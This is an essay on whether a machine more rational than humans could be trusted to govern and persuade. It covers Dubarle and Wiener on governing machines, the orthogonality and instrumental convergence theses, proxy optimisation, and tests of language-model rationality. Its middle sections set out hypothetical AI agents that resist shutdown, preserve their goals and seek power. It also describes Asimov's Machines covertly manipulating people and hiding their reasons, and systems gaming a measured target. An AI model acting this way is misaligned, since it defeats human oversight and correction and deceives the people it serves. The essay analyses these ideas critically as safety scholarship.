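# Could a machine more rational than humans be trusted to run society and persuade people?

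## The argument for handing power to a more rational machine

Proposals to let machines govern date from the first years of the electronic computer. Supporters argue that human rulers lack information, get tired, take bribes, and act out of anger or fear, and that a machine without these failings might govern better. People also asked early on whether the public would accept such a machine, and whether it would do so for good reasons. Today the machines in question are AI systems, which are computer systems that do work needing judgement. The early discussion is still a good place to begin, because its participants stated most of the later arguments on both sides when there were hardly any working computers.

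### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* published Dominique Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics* under a headline announcing the "machine à gouverner", the machine for governing. Dubarle was a Dominican friar and theologian with a keen interest in logic. In the book, published two months earlier, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the very first articles on the new calculating machines in the general press. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French technology critics Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints it in full.

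Dubarle listed machines that already existed or seemed near: a device that lets a blind person read print by ear, a sorter of library references, a predictor that aims an anti-aircraft gun where a pilot will probably be, a machine to run a postal cheque office, and a chess player. They all gather data and work towards a result, which he noticed could be a decision as well as a piece of knowledge. He suggested giving such a machine figures on production and markets, the average psychology of the population and the measures open to a government, so that it could work out what would probably happen next. He could even conceive of a state apparatus that covered every political decision and might make up, "for good or ill, who knows", for the obvious inadequacy of political minds and institutions.

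Dubarle then reasoned from game theory, a new branch of mathematics in which John von Neumann had studied situations where each player's best move depends on what the others do. Dubarle granted that human affairs allow no exact solution, only probable values. But the gun predictor already worked with probabilities, and chess machines showed that a device could pick a good move, at least within limits. He compared government to a game with many players, a mass of data and incomplete rules. A state with the right machine would be the shrewdest player at every level ("best-informed" in Wiener's English version) and the sole coordinator of everyone's separate decisions. It could then leave every other player a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. If a manufacturer meant to ignore the plan, for example, the state would have foreseen it and arranged orders, credit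 and prices so that ignoring the plan cost more than following it, with no need to send the police.

Dubarle then explained why he thought all this was some way off. Unlike the rules of chess, the rules of human games change during play, partly because the play creates new situations and partly because the players react to each result, sometimes very quickly. His example was the Gallup poll's failure, a few weeks earlier, to predict President Truman's re-election. As far as he could judge, such predictions could be stable under only two conditions. The first is that most players are unaware enough of the game for informed players to exploit them, and the informed may even find ways to paralyse public awareness. The second is that the players have enough goodwill to leave decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges.

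Dubarle overstated his case when he called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics. He derived neither condition from game theory, and he did not address the possibility of a machine that revised its forecasts as fast as the public changed its mind. His point is stronger as an observation about politics, since a ruler who governs by prediction has an interest in keeping the governed predictable.

Dubarle was not advocating any of this. He feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness" of the masses would depend on deliberate injustice, and he advised the founders of cybernetics to recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. Triclot reads the article as a dystopia and adds that Dubarle soon became less alarmed. In September 1950, Dubarle assured readers of the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to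 think about it.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted Dubarle at length and answered that the governing machine was not frightening in itself, because it was far too crude to cope with the range of probability in human affairs and so could not yet take control of humanity. The more immediate danger was that an individual or a bloc could use such machines, helpless in themselves, to tighten control over everyone else. Political leaders could achieve much the same effect without machines, by using techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. Wiener believed that both sides in the Cold War were already doing something similar.

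Wiener also complained that Americans took pride in their "know-how" but lacked "know-what", the ability to determine what their purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and cared only for the mechanism, not the music. A society that thought this way would accept skillful machine-made decisions without asking about the principles behind them. He compared such a society to the father in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", who wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine that cannot learn is just as literal-minded, so people should examine the laws of its action before they let it decide anything. One that can learn is more like the genie in the bottle, under no obligation to decide as its owners would have done. Wiener also regarded bureaus, armies and corporations as machines, made of flesh and blood,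 that give wrong answers to people who ask the wrong questions.

Wiener had based the reassuring half of this reply on the machines of 1950, and within ten years he was less reassured. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described a draughts program that learned from its past games and, after ten to twenty hours, could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener argued that the makers of such machines no longer had completely effective control over them. The machines' speed made them harder to control, because people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished. A factory owner who used a program to maximize bottle production could go bankrupt, with a mountain of unsaleable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also drew on the history of slavery to argue that a master wants a slave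 to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing their Roman owners.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this the problem of alignment, meaning the match between a system's aims and those that its makers, or the people affected, want it to have. A system's aims are what it in fact pursues, which may differ from what its makers intended and from the aims it reports. The makers and the people affected may also want different things. A governing machine that served a dictator would be well aligned with its owner, but it would be the danger that Wiener had described in 1950.

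In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that some people hand decisions to machines because they admire their speed and accuracy. Others, he suspected, want to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision, so they shift that responsibility to a device they cannot fully understand but which has a "presumed objectivity". Shipwrecked sailors draw lots for the same reason when they must choose whom to eat. He admitted that this motive is hard to establish in any particular case. If he was right, though, people's eagerness to hand over a decision is little evidence of how well the machine will make it.

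### Asimov's benevolent machines

Asimov (1950) imagined how the same arrangement might turn out well. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, four Machines manage the Earth's economy. They cannot enforce their instructions, but people follow them because doing so is the wisest course, and war, unemployment and famine have ended. Then small errors appear, and the World Co-ordinator suspects that an anti-Machine society is disobeying on purpose.

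The robot psychologist Susan Calvin has another explanation. She says the Machines treat each executive's habit of disobedience as data and adjust the next instruction so that disobeying it still produces the result they want. In her view, they caused the errors themselves to ease their opponents out of positions of influence. When the Co-ordinator asks a Machine for its reasons, it replies only that "the matter admits of no explanation". Calvin takes this to mean that the truth would hurt human pride.

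Asimov's happy world therefore meets both of Dubarle's conditions, since the public defers and is ignorant. It is happy because Asimov gave the Machines good aims. A law built into every robot forbids it to harm people, and the Machines apply that law to humanity as a whole. Nobody in the story can check the Machines' aims, and Calvin admits that she is guessing from a lifetime's experience with robots.

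### The argument and the opposing argument

Delegation, in what follows, means giving a machine the power to decide and not only to advise. Without the fiction and the Cold War, the argument for it runs like this:

1. Machines are, or will become, more rational than people.
2. Weaker emotions make them more reliable and less dangerous.
3. A more rational ruler makes better decisions for the ruled.
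4. Machines can win people over by argument.
5. So delegating power to them would be safe and right.

Supporters need to show only that a machine would govern better than existing governments, not that it would govern perfectly. Dubarle, writing three years after a world war, thought the failings of those governments were obvious to everyone. In "Evidence", the story before "The Evitable Conflict", Calvin says that a robot would make the best civil executive possible because it would be incapable of tyranny, corruption, stupidity or prejudice.

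The claims about rationality and emotion are separate, since a machine might feel no anger and still reason badly. Whether rationality leads to better decisions depends on the ruler's aims. Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing means to one's aims, whatever they are, so a skilful ruler with bad aims can do more harm than a clumsy one. The claim that the machine could win people over suggests that nobody would need to force it on the public, and seems to make its rule rightful, because the public would have agreed to it. But whether a machine's rule is safe is a different question from whether it is rightful. A machine might run a health service well although nobody had given it the right to, and an elected parliament might lawfully hand power to a machine that then ruined the country.

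One objection to all this is that a machine able to win support can win it whether or not it deserves it. "Evidence" contains an example. Opponents of Stephen Byerley, a candidate for mayor, say he is a robot, which would make him unable to strike a human being. His own campaign quietly spreads the word that he has never hit anyone and cannot. Byerley then punches a heckler in front of a worldwide audience and wins the election. Calvin later hints that the heckler was a second robot. Byerley turns out to be a very good mayor, but voters could not have learned that from the punch, and a bad candidate could have staged the same scene.

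Suppose people begin by thinking a machine is as likely to deserve power as not. If a deserving machine would win their support nine times in ten, and an undeserving one three times in ten, then winning their support raises the probability that the machine deserves power from 50 to 75 per cent. If either kind would win nine times in ten, the probability stays at 50 per cent. So the claim that machines can win people over may undermine the conclusion it is meant to support, because the better an undeserving machine is at persuasion, the less anyone can infer from the public's agreement.

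The opposing argument does not show that a popular machine is a bad one. It is weaker when machines use rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind with relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject, because a bad case then has a fair chance of failing. It is strongest against manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. It also applies to human politicians, some of whom have won elections they did not deserve to win. Whether machines are a special case depends on how much more persuasive they are than politicians, and on whether voters could remove them afterwards.

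### What people would be handing over, and how much

As late as 1980, Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the school that trains France's senior civil servants, held that governing machines were not in themselves machines for influencing people. In his view, they answered questions that human beings always framed. His article in *Le Monde*, which Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint beside Dubarle's, did warn about the spread of automated files on citizens.

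That description fitted a filing system, but it does not fit a large language model, the kind of AI system at the centre of the present debate. Developers first train such a model on an enormous amount of text by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment, then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The resulting program can converse on almost any subject. The same model could draft a regulation, explain a decision made under it, and argue with the person who objects.

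Developers can also turn a model into an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction. They connect it to tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it reaches the goal or stops. Such an agent can act on the world, and much of the current advice on managing it concerns ways of stopping it. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an AI safety report with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on its steering committee, includes interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles for handling the risks of agents. Wiener asked for the same thing in 1964, when he wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

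Talk of "letting AI govern" tends to blur how much power the machine would receive. A claim for housing benefit can illustrate four degrees of delegation.

| Degree | What happens to the claim | What it takes to stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | The system recommends an answer and an official decides | The official disagrees with the advice |
| Deciding with human approval | The system decides, but the decision has no effect until an official approves it | The official withholds approval |
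| Deciding subject to appeal | The decision takes effect at once, and the claimant can ask a person to overturn it | The claimant notices, objects and wins |
| Deciding finally | The decision takes effect and nobody can overturn it | Nothing can stop it |

The largest practical change is the move from requiring an official's approval to relying on appeals. When approval is required, a mistake can hurt someone only if an official whose job is to review the decision lets it through. With appeals, the person already hurt has to challenge the mistake, and they may be ill, poor or unaware that anything went wrong.

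How much power a machine has on paper can also differ from how much it has in practice. An official who approves several hundred of its decisions a day, with no time to read them, is in effect letting the machine decide. Asimov's Machines formally only advise, yet nobody on Earth can go against them. Conversely, an AI system that a government calls a minister may only be giving advice.

Dubarle and Asimov both wrote about machines with something close to the final say over a whole economy or state. The numbered argument needs far stronger support to justify that much power than to justify a limited advisory role. If a machine merely advises on benefit claims, a good record of advice may be reason enough to use it. If it has the final say over vital functions such as courts, energy supply or defence, people need to be confident in advance of its aims as well as its skill, because they are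 giving up the means of correcting it. Someone could accept every premise about the machine's abilities and still want it only to advise, much as a patient can believe that the surgeon knows best and still expect to be asked for consent.

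## What rationality is and whether it brings good aims

Supporters of delegation argue that because machines are more rational than people, they would make better decisions for the people they rule. How well this follows depends on what "rational" means. Decision theorists mean that someone's beliefs fit the evidence and their choices fit their aims. In everyday speech, people often also mean that the aims themselves are sensible. A machine could meet the decision theorists' standard and still have appalling aims, so supporters of delegation need to say which standard they think it meets.

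### Rational belief and rational choice

Rational people change their minds by the right amount when they get new evidence. The usual standard for the right amount is Bayes' rule, which takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H | E) is the probability of a hypothesis H given a piece of evidence E. Suppose a planner puts the chance of a failed harvest at 20 per cent. The spring then turns out dry, which happens before 80 per cent of failed harvests and 20 per cent of good ones. The probability of a dry spring and a failed harvest was 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and the probability of a dry spring and a good harvest was 0.2 × 0.8, also 0.16. Since these are equal, the planner should raise the estimate of failure to 50 per cent. Raising it to 80 per cent would ignore the fact that most harvests succeed.

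For choices, the standard is expected utility. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, for how much the person prefers it. An option's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the person takes that option:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The walker rates getting wet at 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella at 5, and staying dry without one at 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. But if the three ratings were 2, 4 and 8, leaving the umbrella would be worth 4.4 and taking it only 4. The walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the right choice has changed because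 it depends on how strongly the walker prefers one outcome to another.

Utility in this sense reflects whatever a person prefers, which need not be money, pleasure or self-interest. Someone who would rather give to charity than eat expensive dinners can maximise expected utility by giving. The formula does require preferences to be coherent, meaning that they fit together. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive in circles for ever without ending up better off by their own standards, and anyone who noticed could make money from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that people who do not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them this way lose little by being somewhat incoherent, and may save some effort.

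The formula combines one decision-maker's preferences, and a score of 10 on Alice's scale has no fixed relation to a score of 10 on Bob's. A ruler who wants to maximise the utility of a whole population therefore has to decide first how much each person's preferences should count, which is a judgement about fairness rather than a calculation.

Johanna Thoma notes that philosophers often regard expected utility as a precise version of instrumental rationality. The reference article *Rationality* calls this definition too narrow because it covers only the choice of means. The article holds that rationality in the ordinary sense is reasonableness, which requires sensible goals as well as justified beliefs and judicious decisions. An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the difference between the two views. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he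 does not care at all about pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but he points out that such a man could still be extremely good at planning.

### Intelligence, knowledge and impartiality

Supporters of machine government often confuse rationality with other qualities a good ruler needs, such as intelligence. In *Fictional Mechanical Minds*, the legal philosopher Paolo Capriati (2025) observes that a thermostat acts perfectly rationally, in the instrumental sense, when it keeps a room at the right temperature, though nobody would call it intelligent. Intelligence also involves the range and difficulty of the problems someone can solve. Writers on advanced AI often ignore this difference. Bostrom, for example, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at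 prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

Rationality is also different from knowledge. A central planner can reason faultlessly from false harvest figures sent in by local officials and cause a famine. Rationality does not imply impartiality either. A judge who wants to enrich his brother can do so efficiently, weighing the evidence about his risk of arrest exactly as Bayes' rule requires. So a machine could be better informed than any minister, better at solving problems and entirely consistent, and still favour its owner.

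### Two planners with the same forecasts

Suppose two planners must choose between two industrial plans. Plan A adds 4 units of output but has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Plan B adds 1 unit and kills nobody. The planners have the same evidence and agree on every forecast, but one counts only output, while the other also subtracts 0.05 units for each death.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
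|---|---|---|
| Added output | 4 | 1 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 0 |
| Score counting only output | 4 | 1 |
| Score subtracting 0.05 per death | 4 − 5 = −1 | 1 |

The planner who counts only output chooses plan A, and the other chooses plan B. Both have updated their beliefs correctly and maximised expected utility, so neither has made a mistake that a more rational colleague could point out. They would still disagree if both were much better at arithmetic, because they differ over what to aim for, which Wiener called "know-what".

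Better information can settle some disputes of this kind. If engineers showed that the chance of an accident was 2 per cent, plan A would score 3 for the planner who counts deaths, and both planners would choose it. The planner who counts deaths prefers plan A as long as the risk is below 6 per cent. A supporter of machine government could reasonably reply that much political argument is like this, between people who want similar things but disagree about what will work. But no discovery about the risk could change the other planner's choice, because that planner does not count deaths. That planner would switch to plan B if each death took more than 0.03 units off the score.

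*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, a New Atlantis essay critical of attempts to design moral machines, argues that calculating consequences requires agreement on how to value outcomes as well as great powers of prediction, and that moral inquiry is largely a debate over those values. In one of its examples, a robot babysitter must decide whether to let a child have ice cream. The robot could know everything about fat, sugar and childhood sadness and still have to decide how much the child's pleasure matters. Capriati gives the example of three people in a library who disagree about whether to open a window. The person sitting nearest may know best whether insects will fly in, but the best position for the window usually depends on what the people in the room want.

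### Whether any level of intelligence can go with any aim

The two planners are an example of what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts hardly any limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. Final goals are those that an agent pursues for their own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point is a possible mind. His examples include an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that aims to maximize the number of paperclips.

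The argument for the thesis is that searching for effective plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a version of this argument from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a system can work out how many paperclips would result from each possible action, an engineer can make a paperclip-seeking agent by connecting that answer to whatever controls the system's behaviour. The system doesn't need to value people, or even paperclips, to work out how many paperclips would result.

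Bostrom allows for exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A larger limitation is that the thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. *Informal Safety Guarantees* points out that people should not expect a machine to exist merely because someone could build it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for defending the modest claim about possibility and then arguing as though they had shown that hostile aims were probable.

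In 2012, Bostrom also suggested that a machine that valued only the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Developers now have large language models, which are trained on text full of what people care about, so it is no longer obvious that the simpler goal is easier to build in.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and intelligence always comes with values. This is a fair reason to doubt that real minds get their goals at random, but a much weaker reason to expect benevolence, since the people who have run police states also had evolved intelligence.

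Even the modest version of the thesis greatly weakens the case for delegation. If a highly intelligent machine could have bad aims, the public cannot infer from its intelligence that its aims are good, and would need evidence about that particular machine.

### Why different aims may lead to similar behaviour

One might think that a machine with odd but harmless aims would do no harm. Omohundro (2008) argued against this, and Bostrom developed the argument into what he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. In outline, it goes like this:

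1. An agent has a goal that extends into the future, and it chooses actions that make success more likely.
2. If someone turns it off, it can do nothing more for that goal, so for most goals it has a reason to avoid shutdown.
3. If someone changes its goal, its later actions will serve the new goal. By the standard of its present goal this is usually a loss, so it has a reason to prevent the change.
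4. Money, energy, computing power and knowledge are useful for almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them.
5. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reasons to do some of the same things.

Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Nobody gave it the goal of surviving, but it cannot win games if it is unplugged, so a sufficiently capable one would try to stop people from unplugging it, even without fear or ambition. A modest goal does not remove the problem. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep collecting resources to recheck that it had made 32, provided that doing so did not sacrifice anything it cared about.

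The step about keeping one's goals is the least intuitive, since people often change theirs. Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether it should care about ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it does not switch. Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine threatens to smash the maximiser unless it takes up conservation, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser then changes its goal for the sake of the paperclips. Bostrom lists other exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it.

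Critics have mostly attacked the step from having a reason to acting on it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that this step requires substantial extra assumptions, including an account of how an agent balances conflicting goals. A robot that wants both to win at chess and to obey its owner has reasons both to resist being switched off and to allow it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about the degree to which agents seek power. States seek power, but a state that gives even modest weight to the welfare of people abroad need not destroy every rival. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

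Others have formalised the argument mathematically to see how much of it holds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a theorem about an agent that can go left, go right or shut down. Under most possible reward schemes, shutting down ranks last because the agent can't then reach any other state. But this result counts possible reward schemes, and developers do not choose theirs at random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, does assume that an agent's desires are random, and finds that instrumental rationality then produces only biases. One of them is towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom had conjectured.

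In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) gives a mixed answer to the title's question. He defines power as the range of probabilities of different outcomes that an agent can bring about, and considers an agent whose preferences are set at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, since a surviving agent can remain inactive, as a destroyed one must, but can also act.

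Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the result often gives no prediction for such choices. Tarsney gives an example with four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to one half, leaving the rest at one sixth each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should rule that one out, because it is then certain to succeed instead of having a five-in-six chance. An agent that wants a single outcome should raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a one-in-two chance instead of one in three. We therefore can't tell which option an agent would count as more power without knowing something about its aims.

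The ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is an important exception. It is useful for almost every aim, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents of this kind, unless they are already well placed or seeking it has very serious drawbacks. His result predicts much less in a world where many parties hold power and reaching for more is risky. A machine that advises on housing benefit is in that situation, but one with the final say over vital functions would be much closer to absolute power, so the theoretical worry grows with the power people propose to delegate. Tarsney does not claim that actual AI systems have anything like random aims, and he leaves open the possibility that their aims will be good.

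### Whether a fully rational agent would be moral

Some philosophers think the discussion so far has used too narrow an idea of reason. Immanuel Kant held that to act rationally is to act on principles that one could will everyone to follow. Someone who makes a false promise to get a loan relies on a general practice of keeping promises while making an exception for himself, and any reason he could give for the exception would also apply to everyone else. On this view his wrongdoing is a failure of reason, just as a contradiction would be, and a perfectly rational being would not commit it. A machine with no temper or appetites might even follow such principles more easily than people do.

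Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, can reach the same conclusion by a different argument. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real as mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to agree on them, since any rational agent, biological or digital, might recognise such laws as binding. A conclusion about what to do could also lead to action. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe human deliberation as practical in its results, because reflecting on what to do directly moves people to act.

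David Hume is the classic opponent of the view that rationality brings good aims. He wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". If he was right, reasoning cannot produce a motive unless the reasoner already wants something. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, because a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts, even if such facts exist and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them. A Kantian would say, perhaps rightly, that such a machine was not fully rational, but it could still run the economy extremely effectively.

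According to Häggström, reason brings morality with it only if three claims are true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Suppose, for illustration, that the first has an even chance of being true, and that each of the others has an even chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then one in eight. A convinced Kantian would put these probabilities much higher, but few people would let a machine run a country's courts and power stations because of a contested position in moral philosophy.

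Even if all three claims are true, the result might not be good for the people being governed. Häggström discusses Bostrom's case in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a machine that recognised this morality and acted on it would have a strong moral reason to replace us with something that produced pleasure better. Kant's morality would be better for humans, but it might not suit supporters of machine government either, since a machine that respected people as capable of governing themselves could well decline to govern them.

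Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection, which does not require proving that morality is objective. They say that supporters of the standard argument for catastrophic risk from AI use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent machines would escape human control assumes a general intelligence like ours but much greater, able to outthink us about anything, while the claim that such machines could have any goal treats intelligence only as skill in achieving a given goal. People with general intelligence can also ask whether a task is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may let the child win because the point is for both to enjoy the game. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. If it can realise that it cannot win once someone turns it off,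 or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, they ask why it could never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström answers that the program could certainly consider whether something is more important than winning without accepting that it is. Intelligence helps an agent reject false claims as well as find true ones. If "important" means "leading to more wins", nothing is more important than winning. If it means "required by the Ten Commandments", the program can agree that killing everyone would break them and still have no reason to care. All its broad thinking, including about robbery, serves the goal of winning, so Häggström sees no need for a second notion of intelligence.

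This argument works for a machine that has a single fixed goal, but Häggström concedes that assuming such a machine is possible is slightly circular as a reply to moral realists. People do not seem to have such a goal, and a trained AI system may not either. Müller and Cannon therefore have good reason to say that a broadly intelligent machine might reflect on its aims and revise them. But they give no assurance that the new aims would be better, and people have reasoned their way into fanaticism as well as out of it. Müller and Cannon also accept that powerful AI with merely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

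Some writers would settle the matter by redefining the terms. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests counting the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence, while *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls that ability wisdom and would have engineers build it as a separate layer. Either usage is reasonable, but the choice affects the argument for delegation, which is open to a version of Müller and Cannon's charge. The evidence that machines are more rational than people will mostly be evidence of skill, such as accurate forecasts and consistent choices, but whether they would make better decisions for the people they rule depends on their aims. If being rational includes having reasonable aims, then testing a machine's skill alone cannot establish that it is more rational than people.

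### Optimising a measurable stand-in for welfare

People who built a machine to govern would want it to promote something like welfare. No instrument measures welfare, so they would probably use figures that correlate with it, such as income, life expectancy or hospital waiting lists. The makers of the planner that counted only output may have cared a great deal about deaths but left them out of the data it used.

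Omohundro illustrates the problem with a chess robot that has a register counting the games it has won. If its designers define its goal as making that number as large as possible, the robot can increase the number directly without playing chess. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal as what one wants to happen in the world. This is fairly easy for chess, since the rules define a win.

A planner that is better at pursuing its goal can do less for people's welfare if the goal is only a rough measure of welfare. For example, a planning system might aim to shorten the waiting list for surgery. If it can only change how operating theatres are used, its best plan may be to open them in the evenings, so that 2,000 more patients have their operations and leave the list. A system with more options and more skill in searching them might find that stricter referral rules would take 6,000 people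 off the list without a single operation. By its own measure this plan is three times as good, but it leaves those 6,000 people untreated. The weaker system did more good because, among the few plans it could consider, those that shortened the list also improved patients' health.

Random errors in a measure can mislead a planner even if the measure has no loophole. Suppose a hundred plans are equally good, and the measure is slightly wrong about each, at random. The plan with the highest score will be the one whose benefits are most overstated. If the planner compares ten thousand equally good plans instead, the highest score will tend to be higher, but the actual benefit will be the same.

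Human governments also chase targets, and hospital managers have manipulated waiting lists to meet them. But a human official told to shorten a list usually knows what the list is for, and may refuse or quietly ignore an absurd instruction. A system whose only goal is to improve the number has no such reason to hold back. Adding more measures helps, as a penalty for each death did in the choice between the two industrial plans, but the system will still give no weight to anything that isn't measured.

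It would be better if the system aimed at patients' health and treated the waiting list as evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, a list that shrinks because the referral rules changed is poor evidence that anyone is healthier, so the system would gain nothing by changing the rules. But its makers would first have to give it health as an aim, and they would be relying on figures like the waiting list to check whether they had succeeded.

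## How rational current AI systems are

The argument for delegation starts from the claim that machines are, or soon will be, more rational than people. Researchers test this by giving language models questions that psychologists and economists designed to expose human irrationality. So far the claim holds up best for beliefs, since large models often judge evidence and probability correctly on questions that most people get wrong. It is weaker for choices, because irrelevant details still affect what the models choose, and their stated values are only roughly consistent. Accuracy also does not guarantee that a model will decline to answer when it should.

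### The paired gambles

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded much of this field, published a pair of questions. In the first, people imagine that they have received 1,000 on top of whatever they own, and must choose between an even chance of winning another 1,000 and a sure gain of 500. Most take the sure 500. In the second, they have received 2,000 and must choose between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. Most prefer to gamble.

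| Option | Received at the start | What follows | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Even chance of winning 1,000 or nothing | 2,000 or 1,000, equally likely |
| B | 1,000 | Sure gain of 500 | 1,500 |
| C | 2,000 | Even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing | 2,000 or 1,000, equally likely |
| D | 2,000 | Sure loss of 500 | 1,500 |

Options A and C lead to the same totals with the same probabilities, and so do B and D. Let U be the utility of ending up with a given total. Someone who prefers B to A must have

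U(1,500) > ½ U(1,000) + ½ U(2,000)

and someone who prefers C to D must have

U(1,500) < ½ U(1,000) + ½ U(2,000).

The usual pair of answers conflicts with expected utility because no set of utilities can satisfy both. A cautious person could consistently choose B and D, and a bold one A and C. Most people instead seem to treat the money they have just received as their starting point, play safe with gains and take risks to avoid losses.

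One can defend people who choose differently when the same options are described as gains or losses by saying that losing 1,000 feels worse than failing to win it, so the outcomes are not really the same. But then whoever describes the options can influence the choice. A finance minister can present the same budget as a rise on last year or as a cut from what the previous government promised. A ruler who was not swayed by such descriptions would have a real advantage over most of us.

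### Models from 2023 and 2024

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models sixteen questions of this kind, ten about beliefs and six about preferences. They tested an older model, a newer small one and a newer large one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

On beliefs, progress was steep. Google's older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. On preferences the models became more like us as they grew. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question in six, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. (Some answers were neither rational nor typically human, so Claude 2 was not necessarily right about the other five.)

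The belief scores might partly reflect memory, since textbooks have reprinted these questions with the correct answers for decades. But the same books would also have included the preference questions, and the larger models still gave the answers people typically give. Bini and colleagues also used a task the models could not have memorised, in which they had to forecast a random series after seeing forty of its values. The small models, like people, overestimated how long a high or low value would last, while the larger ones estimated this almost correctly.

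Their tentative explanation is that more data and computing power help a model find statistical truths, while training it on people's ratings of its answers may pass on human tastes. A short instruction to think as a rational investor using expected utility made both kinds of answers modestly more rational.

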